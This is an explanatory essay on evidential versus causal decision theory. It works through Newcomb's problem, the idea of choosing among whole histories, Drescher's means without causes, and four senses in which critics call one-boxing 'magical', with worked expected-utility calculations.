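# Does evidential decision theory choose between whole histories, and is that magical?

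## What do evidential and causal decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when she is uncertain what will come of them. In most versions, she should take the act with the highest expected utility, but evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ on how to calculate it. Under EDT, she takes the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her taking it. Under CDT, she takes the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of everything the act cannot affect. The two rules pick the same act in most ordinary choices, but they can pick different ones when an act is evidence about something it does not help cause. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes and a predictor that philosophers have argued over since 1969.

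### Expected utility, and a case where the theories agree

A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief, or credences. Both theories also use conditional probability. P(B | A), "the probability of B given A", is how likely B is, supposing A is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A) when P(A) is above zero.

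*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, has an everyday example. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass, and she also wants to have fun. Her utilities, and her credences about passing given each act, are these:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (probability 0.9) | −8 (probability 0.1) |
| Don't study | 5 (probability 0.2) | −2 (probability 0.8) |

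At first she mistakenly concludes that she shouldn't study, because she will either pass or fail, and in both cases she has more fun if she doesn't. Not studying does do better than studying in each column of the table, 5 against 1 and −2 against −8. One act dominates another if it does better in every relevant state of the world, and a dominant act is normally the one to take. But she can't hold "I will pass" constant while she varies the act, because studying makes a large difference to whether she passes. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

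So dominance reasoning needs states that are independent of the acts, and "independent" is ambiguous. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if its probability stays the same when we suppose the act is performed. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Passing the exam is not independent of the student's act in either sense, so the student's case doesn't require us to choose between them. Requiring probabilistic independence gives EDT, and requiring causal independence gives CDT. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, each camp accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

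### The two formulas

The classic exposition of EDT is Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In symbols, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ_w P(w | A) · u(w)

Here w is a history, a complete way the world could be from beginning to end, including the agent's act. For each history, the formula multiplies how much the agent wants it, u(w), by how probable it is given that she does A, and then adds up the results.

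This formula uses no causal notions, which defenders of EDT count as a strength. Probabilistic independence has a one-line definition, while philosophers have long found causal influence hard to define (Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy). The formula also amounts to a simple principle of rationality, that an agent should never choose an act when she could have chosen one that she would rather learn she was doing.

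David Lewis thought that the simplicity came at too high a price. In *Causal decision theory* (1981) he argued that Newcomb's problem and cases like it show the need for causal distinctions in a theory of rational choice, although Lewis opened by granting that Jeffrey's theory was elegant, powerful and conceptually economical. His own formula can be written like this:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · V(A & K)

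Each K is a hypothesis about what depends causally on the agent's act, and so about what would result from each act she might choose. V(A & K) is how good she expects things to be if she does A and K is true. The weights are her credences in the K's.

It helps to put EDT in the same form. Sort the histories according to which K holds in them, and Jeffrey's sum becomes

V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) · V(A & K)

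This is the same number as before, calculated in more steps. The two theories now differ only in the weight they give each K. EDT uses P(K | A), the agent's credence in K on the supposition that she does A, while CDT uses P(K), her unconditional credence in K, which is the same whichever act she is evaluating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* similarly describes the probabilities of outcomes as depending on the option, with CDT taking this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

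The student's choice shows why this seldom matters. Suppose she has credence 0.2 that she will pass whatever she does, 0.7 that she will pass only if she studies, and 0.1 that she will fail whatever she does. By the CDT formula, studying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. EDT gave the same figures. The theories agree because her decision to study gives her no evidence about which of the three hypotheses is true, so P(K | A) and P(K) are equal. If she thought that gifted students were the ones who bothered to study, the two probabilities would differ even here, though not necessarily by enough to change what she should do.

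Gibbard and Harper (1978) set out a causal theory before Lewis did, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They built it on sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". They held that when a person weighs a major decision, it is rational for her to ask what would happen if she did each act she is considering. The philosopher Brad Armendt counts four versions of CDT from those years, by Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Jordan Howard Sobel, and Brian Skyrms. He finds them very similar in spirit, though with philosophically significant differences.

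The two formulas correspond to two ways of supposing something, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. In indicative supposition, one treats this as information and fits it in with the rest of what one knows. Hitler never used such weapons, so something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Conditional probability measures how likely something is under this kind of supposition. In subjunctive supposition, one considers what would have happened if Germany had got the weapons. Hitler would probably have used them, and the Axis might have won the war. Here one keeps the world as it was up to the relevant time, makes the smallest change that allows the supposed event, and applies the ordinary laws from there. An agent who follows EDT supposes her acts indicatively, while one who follows CDT supposes them subjunctively.

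### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in his 1969 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Last night a predictor examined her brain and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that she would take both. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor has a very good record, but she doesn't know what it forecast. She cares only about getting as much money as she can.

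| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's only power is prediction. The opaque box has no trapdoor, no signal travels back in time, and any money in the box now will still be there when she opens it.

Let the predictor be 90% reliable, in the sense that the agent is 90% confident of a correct forecast whichever act she supposes herself to take. Let utility go by dollars. Given that she takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.9. Given that she takes both, it is 0.1. So by the EDT formula:

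V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value, and it would still be better with a far less reliable predictor. If the predictor's reliability is r, the expected value of taking one box is r × $1,000,000 and that of taking both is $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better whenever r is above 0.5005.

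For CDT there are two hypotheses about how the payoffs depend on the act. Either the million is in the box whatever she does now, or it is absent whatever she does now. Suppose she gives each a credence of 0.5. Then:

U(one box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, and this doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5. If her credence that the opaque box is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. An agent who is nearly sure that she will two-box should expect the opaque box to be empty, and one who is nearly sure that she will one-box should expect it to be full, but in both cases two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

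### The dominance argument

Two-boxers can reach their conclusion without using probabilities. The opaque box is either full or empty, and the agent's choice has no influence over which. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Two-boxing dominates, so she should take both boxes.

This argument has the same form as the student's bad argument for not studying. A causal decision theorist will answer that the student's argument fails because studying helps to cause a pass, whereas one-boxing does nothing to cause the million to be in the box. A defender of EDT will say that the states still depend probabilistically on the acts, which is what matters, since the probability of a full box is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. The dominance argument can't settle the dispute by itself, because whether it applies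 depends on whether it requires causal or probabilistic independence.

Two-boxers have a further argument, which goes back to Nozick. Suppose the agent has a friend who saw the predictor prepare the boxes and wants her to end up with as much money as possible. Whether the friend saw an empty box or a full one, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent can work this out even if she has no such friend. Usually a person has to act on limited information because she can't tell which act is best in light of all the facts. Here she can tell, but an agent who follows EDT one-boxes anyway. Lewis called this "managing the news". One-boxers often reply that they nearly always get the million.

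The puzzle is science fiction, but real decisions may share its structure. Spencer, reviewing the 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, mentions monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas as possible examples. Suppose two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing dominates, so CDT favours it. But suppose one prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who is much like her, will choose as she does. Her expected sentence is 2.4 years given that she stays silent and 4 years given that she confesses, so EDT favours silence.

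Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. In the most recent PhilPapers Survey, in late 2020, 1,071 of 1,785 respondents answered the question. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 39.0% of them accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. The remaining 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer it.

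### Prediction, determinism and the fixed past

A common reaction to the story is that an agent has no real choice today if someone could foresee last night what she would choose. Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on determinism, the thesis that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. If determinism is true, a predictor who knew enough about last night's world could in principle be right every time. But for 90% reliability, it is enough that the state of a person's brain in the evening is good evidence of what she will do the next day. People already predict their friends' choices in a similar way, though less well.

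Compatibilism is the view that an agent can choose freely even if determinism is true. A compatibilist can therefore treat the agent's choice as a real one, however the predictor works. Compatibilism is much more popular than either answer to Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople reports 59.2% for compatibilism, against 18.8% for libertarianism (the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out) and 11.2% for the view that there is no free will.

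One-boxers and two-boxers can therefore agree on nearly everything in the story, including that the agent has a choice, that the million either went into the box last night or didn't, and that nothing she does this morning will change that. Yet in the EDT calculation, the probability that it went in is 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both. If the past is fixed, why does the probability of a past event vary with her act?

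## What does it mean to choose among complete histories?

The probability varies because each act has its own set of histories, and those histories don't all share a past. When an EDT agent evaluates one-boxing, she averages over the histories in which she one-boxes. Most of the probability is on histories in which the predictor foresaw this and put the million in the box. When she evaluates two-boxing, she averages over other histories, and most of the probability is on those in which the box has been empty since last night. The two averages can differ without any change to the past.

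In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, turns this into a general account of what a decision is. He assumes that causal relations exist but argues that beliefs about them play no special role in decision. In a section called "The openness of the past", he argues that it is misleading to think of decisions as forks in a road, and that we should think of them as "choices between roads that were separate all along".

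### Forks and separate roads

The more familiar picture of choice is a fork, in which one past leads up to the present and several futures lead away from it. The agent picks one of those futures. All her options have the same past, so she can ignore the past when she compares them.

On Ahmed's picture, an agent's options differ in the past as well as the future, because they include both the unknown causes of her choice and its effects. A student deciding whether to study knows very little about most of the causes of her decision, in her brain and elsewhere. If she studies, those causes were of a kind that led to studying, and if she doesn't, they were different. The difference might be in the positions of a few particles.

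Ahmed grants that these past differences are typically microphysical and don't matter to anyone, which would explain why the fork works well enough in ordinary life. They do matter in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor looked at the causes of the agent's choice to decide whether to put money in a box. They also matter in Ahmed's own case, Betting on the Past, where the payoff depends on what the world used to be like.

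If determinism is true, the roads are separate all along. Suppose two histories obey the same deterministic laws, and the student studies in one and goes out in the other. If their complete states had matched at any earlier moment, the laws would have led to the same evening in both. So the histories differ at every earlier moment, though the difference may be tiny. Without determinism, two histories could match perfectly until the moment of choice and then fork. Ahmed's remarks about roads come at the end of a chapter on deterministic cases, which is where they fit best. EDT itself doesn't require determinism.

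*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, a forum post about Newcomb's problem, reaches a similar picture by a different argument. An agent takes only one of the options she considers. The others never happen, so we have to construct their histories, and nothing requires us to give them the actual past. The post adds that if we value consistency, the most natural construction will involve tweaking the past. The first step seems right, but it only permits us to vary the past. We could also keep the actual past and allow a small break in the actual laws just before the act, whereas the post's construction keeps the laws and changes the past. Valuing consistency doesn't decide between these until we say whether the history should be consistent with the actual past or with the actual laws.

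### Splitting the formula by pasts

In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition, which we can treat as the set of histories in which it is true. One-boxing is then the set of all histories in which the agent takes only the opaque box. When the agent supposes that she does A, she gives zero probability to every history in which she does something else. For each remaining history w, she divides P(w) by P(A) to get P(w | A), so that the probabilities add up to 1. V(A) is the average utility of the remaining histories, weighted by these new probabilities. Each history includes its past, so ruling out histories can change the probabilities of different pasts.

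To see what the past contributes, sort the histories by their prehistories. Write H for a prehistory, the part of a history that lies before the choice. For a history w that begins with H,

P(w | A) = P(H | A) · P(w | A & H)

Put this into Jeffrey's formula, collect the terms for each prehistory, and the result is

V(A) = Σ_H P(H | A) · V(A & H)

V(A & H) is how good the agent expects things to be if H was the past and she does A.

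We can write CDT's formula the same way for Newcomb's problem. Its hypotheses were that the million is in the box whatever she does now, or absent whatever she does now, and which of these is true depends on what happened last night. So it is part of the prehistory, and

U(A) = Σ_H P(H) · V(A & H)

In this problem, the only formal difference between EDT and CDT is that EDT weights each past by P(H | A) and CDT weights it by P(H). Both theories consider more than one past, because the agent doesn't know which one is actual, and both assign the same value to each combination of a past and an act. Here, H only needs to specify the contents of the box. If H were a complete prehistory and the laws were deterministic, half of the combinations of a past with one of the two acts could never occur, and a causal decision theorist would need some other way to give them a value.

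CDT therefore compares whole worlds, as EDT does, and not only futures. The paper *Letters from Long Ago* describes the causal expected utility of an act as a sum over possible worlds, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. The act's utility at a world is an average over the outcomes it might have there. In terms of roads, the agent isn't sure which of several roads she is on, and she considers where the same turning would lead on each. CDT weights each result by how likely she is to be on that road, while EDT weights it by how likely she is to be on that road given that she takes the turning.

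Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, arrive at the same pair of formulas for agents that are part of the environment they act in. In place of a prehistory they have a hidden state s, which contains information about the agent that the agent itself lacks. Their model of a single choice is

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

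where a is the act and e is what the agent observes afterwards. The middle factor is the probability of the act in each hidden state. Under EDT, the agent conditions on the act, so this factor affects her credence about s, and hidden states that make the act likely gain weight. Under CDT, she treats the act as an intervention from outside, which means deleting the middle factor. Once it is gone, the act is no evidence about s, and the weight stays at P(s).

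As Everitt and colleagues describe the dispute, a causal decision theorist thinks that an act under my direct control shouldn't influence my beliefs about things it doesn't affect. A defender of EDT might reply that if the act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, I should treat it as evidence about the hidden state, whether or not the two are causally connected. The two sides disagree about whether to delete one factor from the formula, and the algebra doesn't settle which side is right.

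### The four histories of Newcomb's problem

Let the predictor be 90% reliable again, and suppose that before she deliberates the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an outcome as an act paired with a state. Two acts and two states of the box make four outcomes, which we can now read as four histories:

| History | Probability | Payoff |
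|---|---|---|
| She takes one box, and it is full | 0.45 | $1,000,000 |
| She takes one box, and it is empty | 0.05 | $0 |
| She takes both, and the opaque box is full | 0.05 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both, and the opaque box is empty | 0.45 | $1,000 |

Strictly, each row is a large class of histories that agree on her act and the box but differ in everything else. She cares only about the money, so she can treat each class as one history. The middle two rows are mismatched histories, in which her act differs from the prediction.

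To evaluate one-boxing, she strikes out the last two rows. The first two have a total probability of 0.5, and dividing each row's probability by that total gives 0.9 for the full box and 0.1 for the empty one, so one-boxing is worth $900,000. Striking out the first two rows instead gives $101,000 for two-boxing. Both values are the same as before. Under CDT, she adds the probabilities of the first and third rows to get a 0.5 probability that the box is full, and uses that figure for both acts.

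A full box comes before one-boxing in the first row and before two-boxing in the third, but this doesn't show that there is a fork, because the contents of the box are a very small part of a prehistory. In a deterministic world, the complete prehistories in those two rows would differ somewhere else, while in an indeterministic world they might not. The probabilities in the table and EDT's advice could be the same in either case.

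EDT's recommendation doesn't depend on the even odds either. Suppose she is 90% confident she will two-box. From top to bottom, the four probabilities become 0.09, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.81. The probability that the box is full is still 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. The most likely history by far is now the one in which she takes both boxes and gets $1,000, but EDT still recommends taking one. (CDT's figures do change, to $180,000 for one box and $181,000 for both.) So an agent who follows EDT isn't trying to work out which history she is in and then do what she does in that history.

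The agent's act selects a set of histories rather than a single one, and EDT ranks the sets by their averages. If she takes one box, the first two rows are both still possible, and she may open an empty box. She would like the third row best, since it pays $1,001,000, but no act available to her consists of that row alone, and if she takes both boxes she will probably be in the fourth. "Choosing a history" is a loose description that makes her seem more powerful than she is.

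Now let the predictor's reliability vary, with even odds on the act:

| Reliability | Each matched history | Each mismatched history | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | 0.495 | 0.005 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

With a perfect predictor, EDT gives the mismatched histories no weight. The agent either takes one box and gets the million, or takes both and gets $1,000. This is where people may be most tempted to say that she chooses her past. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, EDT gives no weight to the histories in which the copy chooses differently. If we take the values of the mismatched histories from the payoff table, CDT's figures are still $500,000 and $501,000, but half the weight in each sum is now on a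 history to which the agent gives zero probability.

EDT doesn't need an extra rule to exclude inconsistent histories. The axioms of probability give a contradiction probability zero, so when an agent conditions on taking one box, any history in which she takes both gets probability zero. If she is certain that the predictor is perfect, histories in which the prediction doesn't match her choice had probability zero before she conditioned on anything. So a defender of EDT who points out that the agent compares only consistent histories is describing how conditional probabilities work. This gives someone who doubts that they are the right weights for a decision no new reason to use them.

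EDT favors one-boxing even when the mismatched histories are consistent. With a 60% predictor, those histories have a combined probability of 40%, and one-boxing still has the higher expected value by $199,000. EDT ranks acts by probability-weighted averages in every row of the table. Consistency rules out histories only in the last row, the limiting case where some of the weights reach zero. An argument for one-boxing from consistency would, at best, cover that row.

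Some formal treatments exclude the last row. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability in every hidden state, because the agent couldn't deliberate about an act that it couldn't condition on. If the prediction is part of the hidden state, mismatched histories always have positive probability. They acknowledge that this requirement is slightly odd, because they also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, so its model gives positive probability to acts that it will never take.

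### Consistent with what?

Whether a history is consistent depends on what we hold fixed. In Newcomb's problem there are at least four candidates:

| What we hold fixed | A history this rules out |
|---|---|
| Logic alone | She takes only the opaque box, and she also takes both |
| The laws of nature | The million vanishes from the sealed box overnight |
| The set-up, with a perfect predictor | She takes only the opaque box, and it is empty |
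| Her evidence | The clear box, in which she can see $1,000, is empty |

Logic rules out very little. Taking one box and finding it empty involves no contradiction, even if the predictor has never been wrong.

If the laws are deterministic, they also rule out combining the complete state of last night's world with any act except the one it leads to. But they don't by themselves rule out a mistaken prediction, since predictors can make mistakes in a deterministic world too. Ruling that out requires a predictor whose success the laws guarantee. *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* proposes a collection of beings many orders of magnitude smaller than the player, with extremely fine measuring techniques. If the laws that describe human behaviour are deterministic, these beings can predict the player's choice infallibly, and write him a cheque for a million or for nothing before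 he makes it. The proposal uses no faster-than-light particles or loops in time. With such a predictor, a history in which the prediction doesn't match the choice would break the laws.

More often, the predictor is perfect because whoever tells the story makes it so. A mismatched history then conflicts with the story, though it may break no law. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, build a calculus for EDT that treats this kind of stipulation as a constraint on a model. Their central idea is that observing a variable means constraining it to take a certain value. A simple version would start with a predictor and an agent who each pick one of two options at random, so that each of the four histories has a probability of 0.25. Constraining the prediction to match the act removes the mismatched histories and leaves a total of 0.5. Rescaling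 gives the two matched histories 0.5 each, as in the last row of the table above. Constraining the act to be one-boxing then leaves only the history with the million. The same operation removes the histories that conflict with the story and the ones that conflict with the act, so it is easy to forget that the first constraint came from the person who wrote the problem.

Her evidence is everything she knows. She has seen the $1,000 in the clear box but not the inside of the opaque one, so her evidence fits both histories in which the opaque box is full and histories in which it is empty.

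In EDT, all of this affects the decision through the agent's credences. A history that breaks the laws or contradicts the story has probability zero only if she is certain of the laws or the story. Suppose she is told that the predictor is perfect and is 99% confident of this, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor is a fraud who tosses a coin. She then treats the predictor as 99.5% reliable. The mismatched histories each keep a probability of 0.0025, and two-boxing has an expected value of $6,000 instead of $1,000. A defender of EDT who calls the histories "internally consistent" should therefore say which facts the agent is certain of and what justifies that certainty.

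### Drescher's means without causes

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, defends a similar view of choice in his book *Good and Real* (2006). His talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) gives a short version, set in a virtual world run by a deterministic program. An agent in this world can move one way and get some fruit, or move the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen if it made each move, and goes for the fruit. It was never going to fall off the cliff, partly because of its reasoning about the cliff. For Drescher, choice is this kind of process. In a review of *Good and Real*, Clark quotes Drescher's comparison with a motor, which says that an already determined outcome doesn't imply that the agent made no choice, just as it doesn't imply that a motor exerted no force.

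Drescher then asks us to suppose that the real universe is deterministic too. The total state of the universe a billion years ago was a "raising state" if the laws lead from it to his right hand being up now. If, on a whim, he wants it to have been a raising state, he need only raise his hand, and if he wants it not to have been one, he need only keep his hand down. He grants that he hasn't changed the past and has had no causal influence over it in the usual sense. But he thinks he has exactly as much choice about whether it was a raising state as about whether to raise his hand. If he wanted a raising state but kept his hand down because the past can't be changed, he would be giving up something he could have had.

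Clark reports that Drescher calls the link between the act and the past state a "subjunctive means-end relation". An act can be a means to a state of affairs it doesn't cause, as long as that state would obtain if the agent did the act. Drescher applies this to Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the past was in a state that led her to do so, and the predictor, who examined that state, put the million in. She can take one box for the sake of the million, although she doesn't cause it to be there.

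In the talk, Drescher also calls the act itself "inalterable", since it was determined long ago. A reader commenting on the transcript objects that a different act isn't impossible on its own, even though in a deterministic universe it can't be combined with the same laws and the same earlier state. This correction is useful for anyone who argues from consistency, because they can avoid the contradiction by giving up any one of the three. The commenter doesn't think the objection damages Drescher's main argument.

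Drescher says that the theory in his book could be seen as a modified form of evidentialism. But his agent asks what would be the case if she did the act, while an agent who follows EDT asks how probable things are given that she does it. In the raised-hand example, the two questions have the same answer. Given the deterministic laws, his hand is up in exactly the histories that were in a raising state, so the conditional probability is 1. With a 90% predictor, EDT can use the 90% probability, but it is less clear what Drescher should say would be the case. He admits that a convincing argument would need a theory of this "would be" relation, which the talk doesn't provide. He also leaves open whether a weaker form of the relation connects the choices of imperfectly rational people. Even Clark, who is sympathetic, writes that the argument wasn't intuitive to him on a first pass.

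The example of the hand is also easier to accept than Newcomb's problem. A raising state of the universe is just a state that would lead to a raised hand, so the fact about the past is partly a fact about the act. But the million is money in a box that someone could have counted this morning, and we can describe it completely without mentioning what the agent will do. A two-boxer could agree with everything Drescher says about the hand and still deny that taking one box is a means to getting the million.

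## What do critics mean when they call this magical?

Two-boxers who reject Drescher's argument often find something magical in giving up $1,000 for the sake of money that is already in the box or already missing. They can mean different things by this, and a defender of EDT who answers one complaint may not have answered the others. Here are four of them, numbered because they will come up again:

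1. Influence without a cause: the agent must believe that her act influences things it has no causal path to.
2. A sign treated as a means: the agent may know that she has no such influence, but she treats evidence of a good outcome as if it were a way of getting one.
3. Wishful thinking: the agent arranges to receive good news, and so deceives herself about how things are.
4. Freedom over a fixed history: the agent acts as if she could choose between pasts, when only one past ever happened.

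Charges 1 and 3 accuse her of bad beliefs. Charges 2 and 4 could apply to an agent whose beliefs were all correct.

### Charge 1: influence without a cause

Magical thinking, in the ordinary sense, is the belief that events are causally connected when there is no plausible causal link between them. For example, a student may believe that wearing a lucky charm to an exam will raise her mark. Psychologists call false beliefs of this kind causal illusions, and Gomes-Ng (2024) attributes them to failures to detect the absence of a causal relation. A one-boxer would be thinking magically in this sense if she thought that her choice this morning had caused the box to be filled last night. The philosopher Michael Dummett's imaginary chief, who dances so that his young men will have been brave on a hunt that is already over, may be thinking magically too.

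EDT doesn't require any such belief. An agent who follows EDT can accept that nothing she does now affects the box, because her 0.9 credence that the box is full, given that she takes one box, comes from the predictor's record.

We can distinguish an agent who follows EDT from a believer in magic by changing the story. Suppose that after the predictor has filled or not filled the box, a coin toss that the predictor couldn't foresee decides how many boxes the agent gets. Someone who thought that taking one box could fill it would hope to get one box, but an agent who follows EDT would hope for two. The toss is no evidence about what the predictor did, so a full box is equally likely either way, and two boxes are worth $1,000 more. In the original story she prefers one box because the state of her brain last night led to both the prediction and her choice. These are ordinary causal links, and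 she isn't mistaken about their direction.

A critic might answer that she still behaves like someone with a false causal belief, whatever she would say if asked. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, call something close to this "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they wrongly believed that their action influenced an outcome, without really believing it. This description fits one-boxing better than the lucky charm does. But the agent one-boxes because the expected payoff is higher given one-boxing, and that reason includes no causal belief. We can only say that she acts "as if" she had a false belief if we assume that only a causal belief could make her choice reasonable. A defender of EDT denies that assumption, so the critic needs an argument about reasons, which is charge 2.

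### Charge 2: a sign treated as a means

Lewis made the best-known version of this charge in 1981. He called EDT's advice in Newcomb problems "an irrational policy of managing the news". The news here is about things the agent can't control. He also wrote that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". The proverbial ostrich buries its head to avoid seeing danger, which spares it some bad news but does nothing about the danger. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) takes its title from this remark.

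The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had made a similar point in a 1972 letter to Lewis, which was the first statement of a causal theory of expected utility. In the published letter, Stalnaker (1980) considers an agent who has just taken both boxes. It is now rational for her to bet that she won't get the million. If she had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that she would. But he thinks this gives her no reason to wish she had chosen differently, since she could have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

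James Joyce, a prominent defender of CDT, contrasts an act's efficacy with its auspiciousness. An act is efficacious if it helps to bring about good outcomes, and auspicious if it is a sign of them. The two usually go together, because an act that tends to cause something good is also evidence that the good thing will happen. When the most efficacious act is not the most auspicious, Joyce thinks a rational agent chooses the most efficacious one, even if choosing it is bad news about the world.

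Gibbard and Harper give an example, with no predictor, in which an act is evidence of an outcome it doesn't cause. King David wants Bathsheba, who is another man's wife, but he fears that sending for her would provoke a revolt. He has learned that genes and early childhood determine whether a king is charismatic. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and seldom face successful revolts, while uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often face them. People rebel because of the uncharismatic kings' sneaky, ignoble bearing, not because of their unjust acts. David doesn't know which type he is, but he knows that sending for Bathsheba would be unjust.

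Some invented numbers show how the theories divide. Suppose a successful revolt has a probability of 0.1 against a charismatic king and 0.7 against an uncharismatic one, whatever David does about Bathsheba. Having her is worth 1 to him and a revolt is worth −10. His credence that he is charismatic is 0.7 given that he abstains and 0.3 given that he sends for her. Then the probability of a revolt is 0.28 given that he abstains and 0.52 given that he sends, so

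V(abstain) = 0.28 × (−10) = −2.8

V(send) = 1 + 0.52 × (−10) = −4.2

EDT recommends abstaining. Under CDT, David uses the same credence in his own charisma for both acts. If it is 0.5, the probability of a revolt is 0.4 either way, abstaining is worth −4 and sending is worth −3. Any other credence would give the same difference of 1. (David's reasons here are purely selfish. If he cared about injustice, both theories could tell him to abstain.)

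If David follows EDT, he gives up something he wants and gets only evidence that he was charismatic all along. I think this is a harder case for EDT than Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer at least gets a million dollars.

Jeffrey had a reply to this kind of complaint in *The Logic of Decision*. He saw no effective difference between preferring an act as an act and preferring it as news, because "you make the news". Gallow quotes this line in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* and argues that Newcomb's problem refutes it. Gallow's version is a game show with two doors instead of boxes. The million may be behind the first door, and $10,000 is always behind the second. The predictors are bots that studied the contestant's social media accounts and are only 51% reliable. By EDT, opening only the first door is worth $510,000 and opening both is worth $500,000, so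 she should give up the sure $10,000 even though the bots are barely better than chance.

Gallow locates the problem by splitting each state of the world into two parts. K covers everything that isn't causally downstream of the act, and C covers everything that is. EDT's formula then becomes

V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) · Σ_C P(C | K & A) · u(K & C & A)

When the agent supposes that she does A, both probabilities can change. The change in P(C | K & A) reflects what the act would promote. The change in P(K | A), which CDT leaves out, reflects what the act merely indicates, the good that is already there for her. The contestant makes it true that she opens one door, but she doesn't make it true that the money is behind it. Jeffrey's remark applies only to the news that she opens the door.

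Jeffrey himself came to treat such cases as a difficulty to resolve. His later text *Decision* describes Newcomb problems as ones where the agent sees her acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions she would promote or prevent if she could.

The split in the formula shows where EDT counts signs, but not that counting them is a mistake. Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT is mistaken, but they admit that both ways of weighing K can seem natural. Consulting P(K | A) can seem strange when A can't affect K, though someone who wants to know how much utility she would get from doing A has to consider worlds where she does A, and the probability of K in those worlds is P(K | A). Isaacs and Levinstein also point out that one-boxing doesn't by itself make an agent an ostrich, because other theories recommend it for other reasons. Under functional decision theory, the agent asks what would happen if her decision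 procedure had a different output, and a predictor who ran the same procedure would have got that output too. Under cohesive decision theory, she does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life, before anyone had predicted anything. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore base their case against EDT on a new example, in which a prisoner pays to tamper with a signal about his fate.

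Some of EDT's critics also think that a rational agent should heed some kinds of news. Gallow wants her to ignore news about what the world has provided but to heed news about how much good her act would do. His example is a version of Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. An agent must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted she would go. He is right 90% of the time if she goes to Damascus and 60% of the time if she goes to Aleppo. Orthodox CDT's advice keeps changing as she becomes confident that she will follow it. It recommends Damascus once she is more than 80% confident that she will go to Aleppo, and Aleppo once her confidence drops below 80%. But going to Damascus is the worse mistake. Given that she goes to Aleppo, her chance of living is 40%, and it would have been 60% in Damascus. Given that she goes to Damascus, her chance is 10%, and it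 would have been 90% in Aleppo. This is a good reason to prefer Aleppo, and she can see it only if she considers what each choice indicates about where Death is.

Charge 2 is therefore partly right about EDT. The agent gives a sign the same weight in her decision as a means, although she doesn't confuse the two and can say which is which. Whether that is irrational depends on whether the fact that an act indicates something good is ever a reason to do it.

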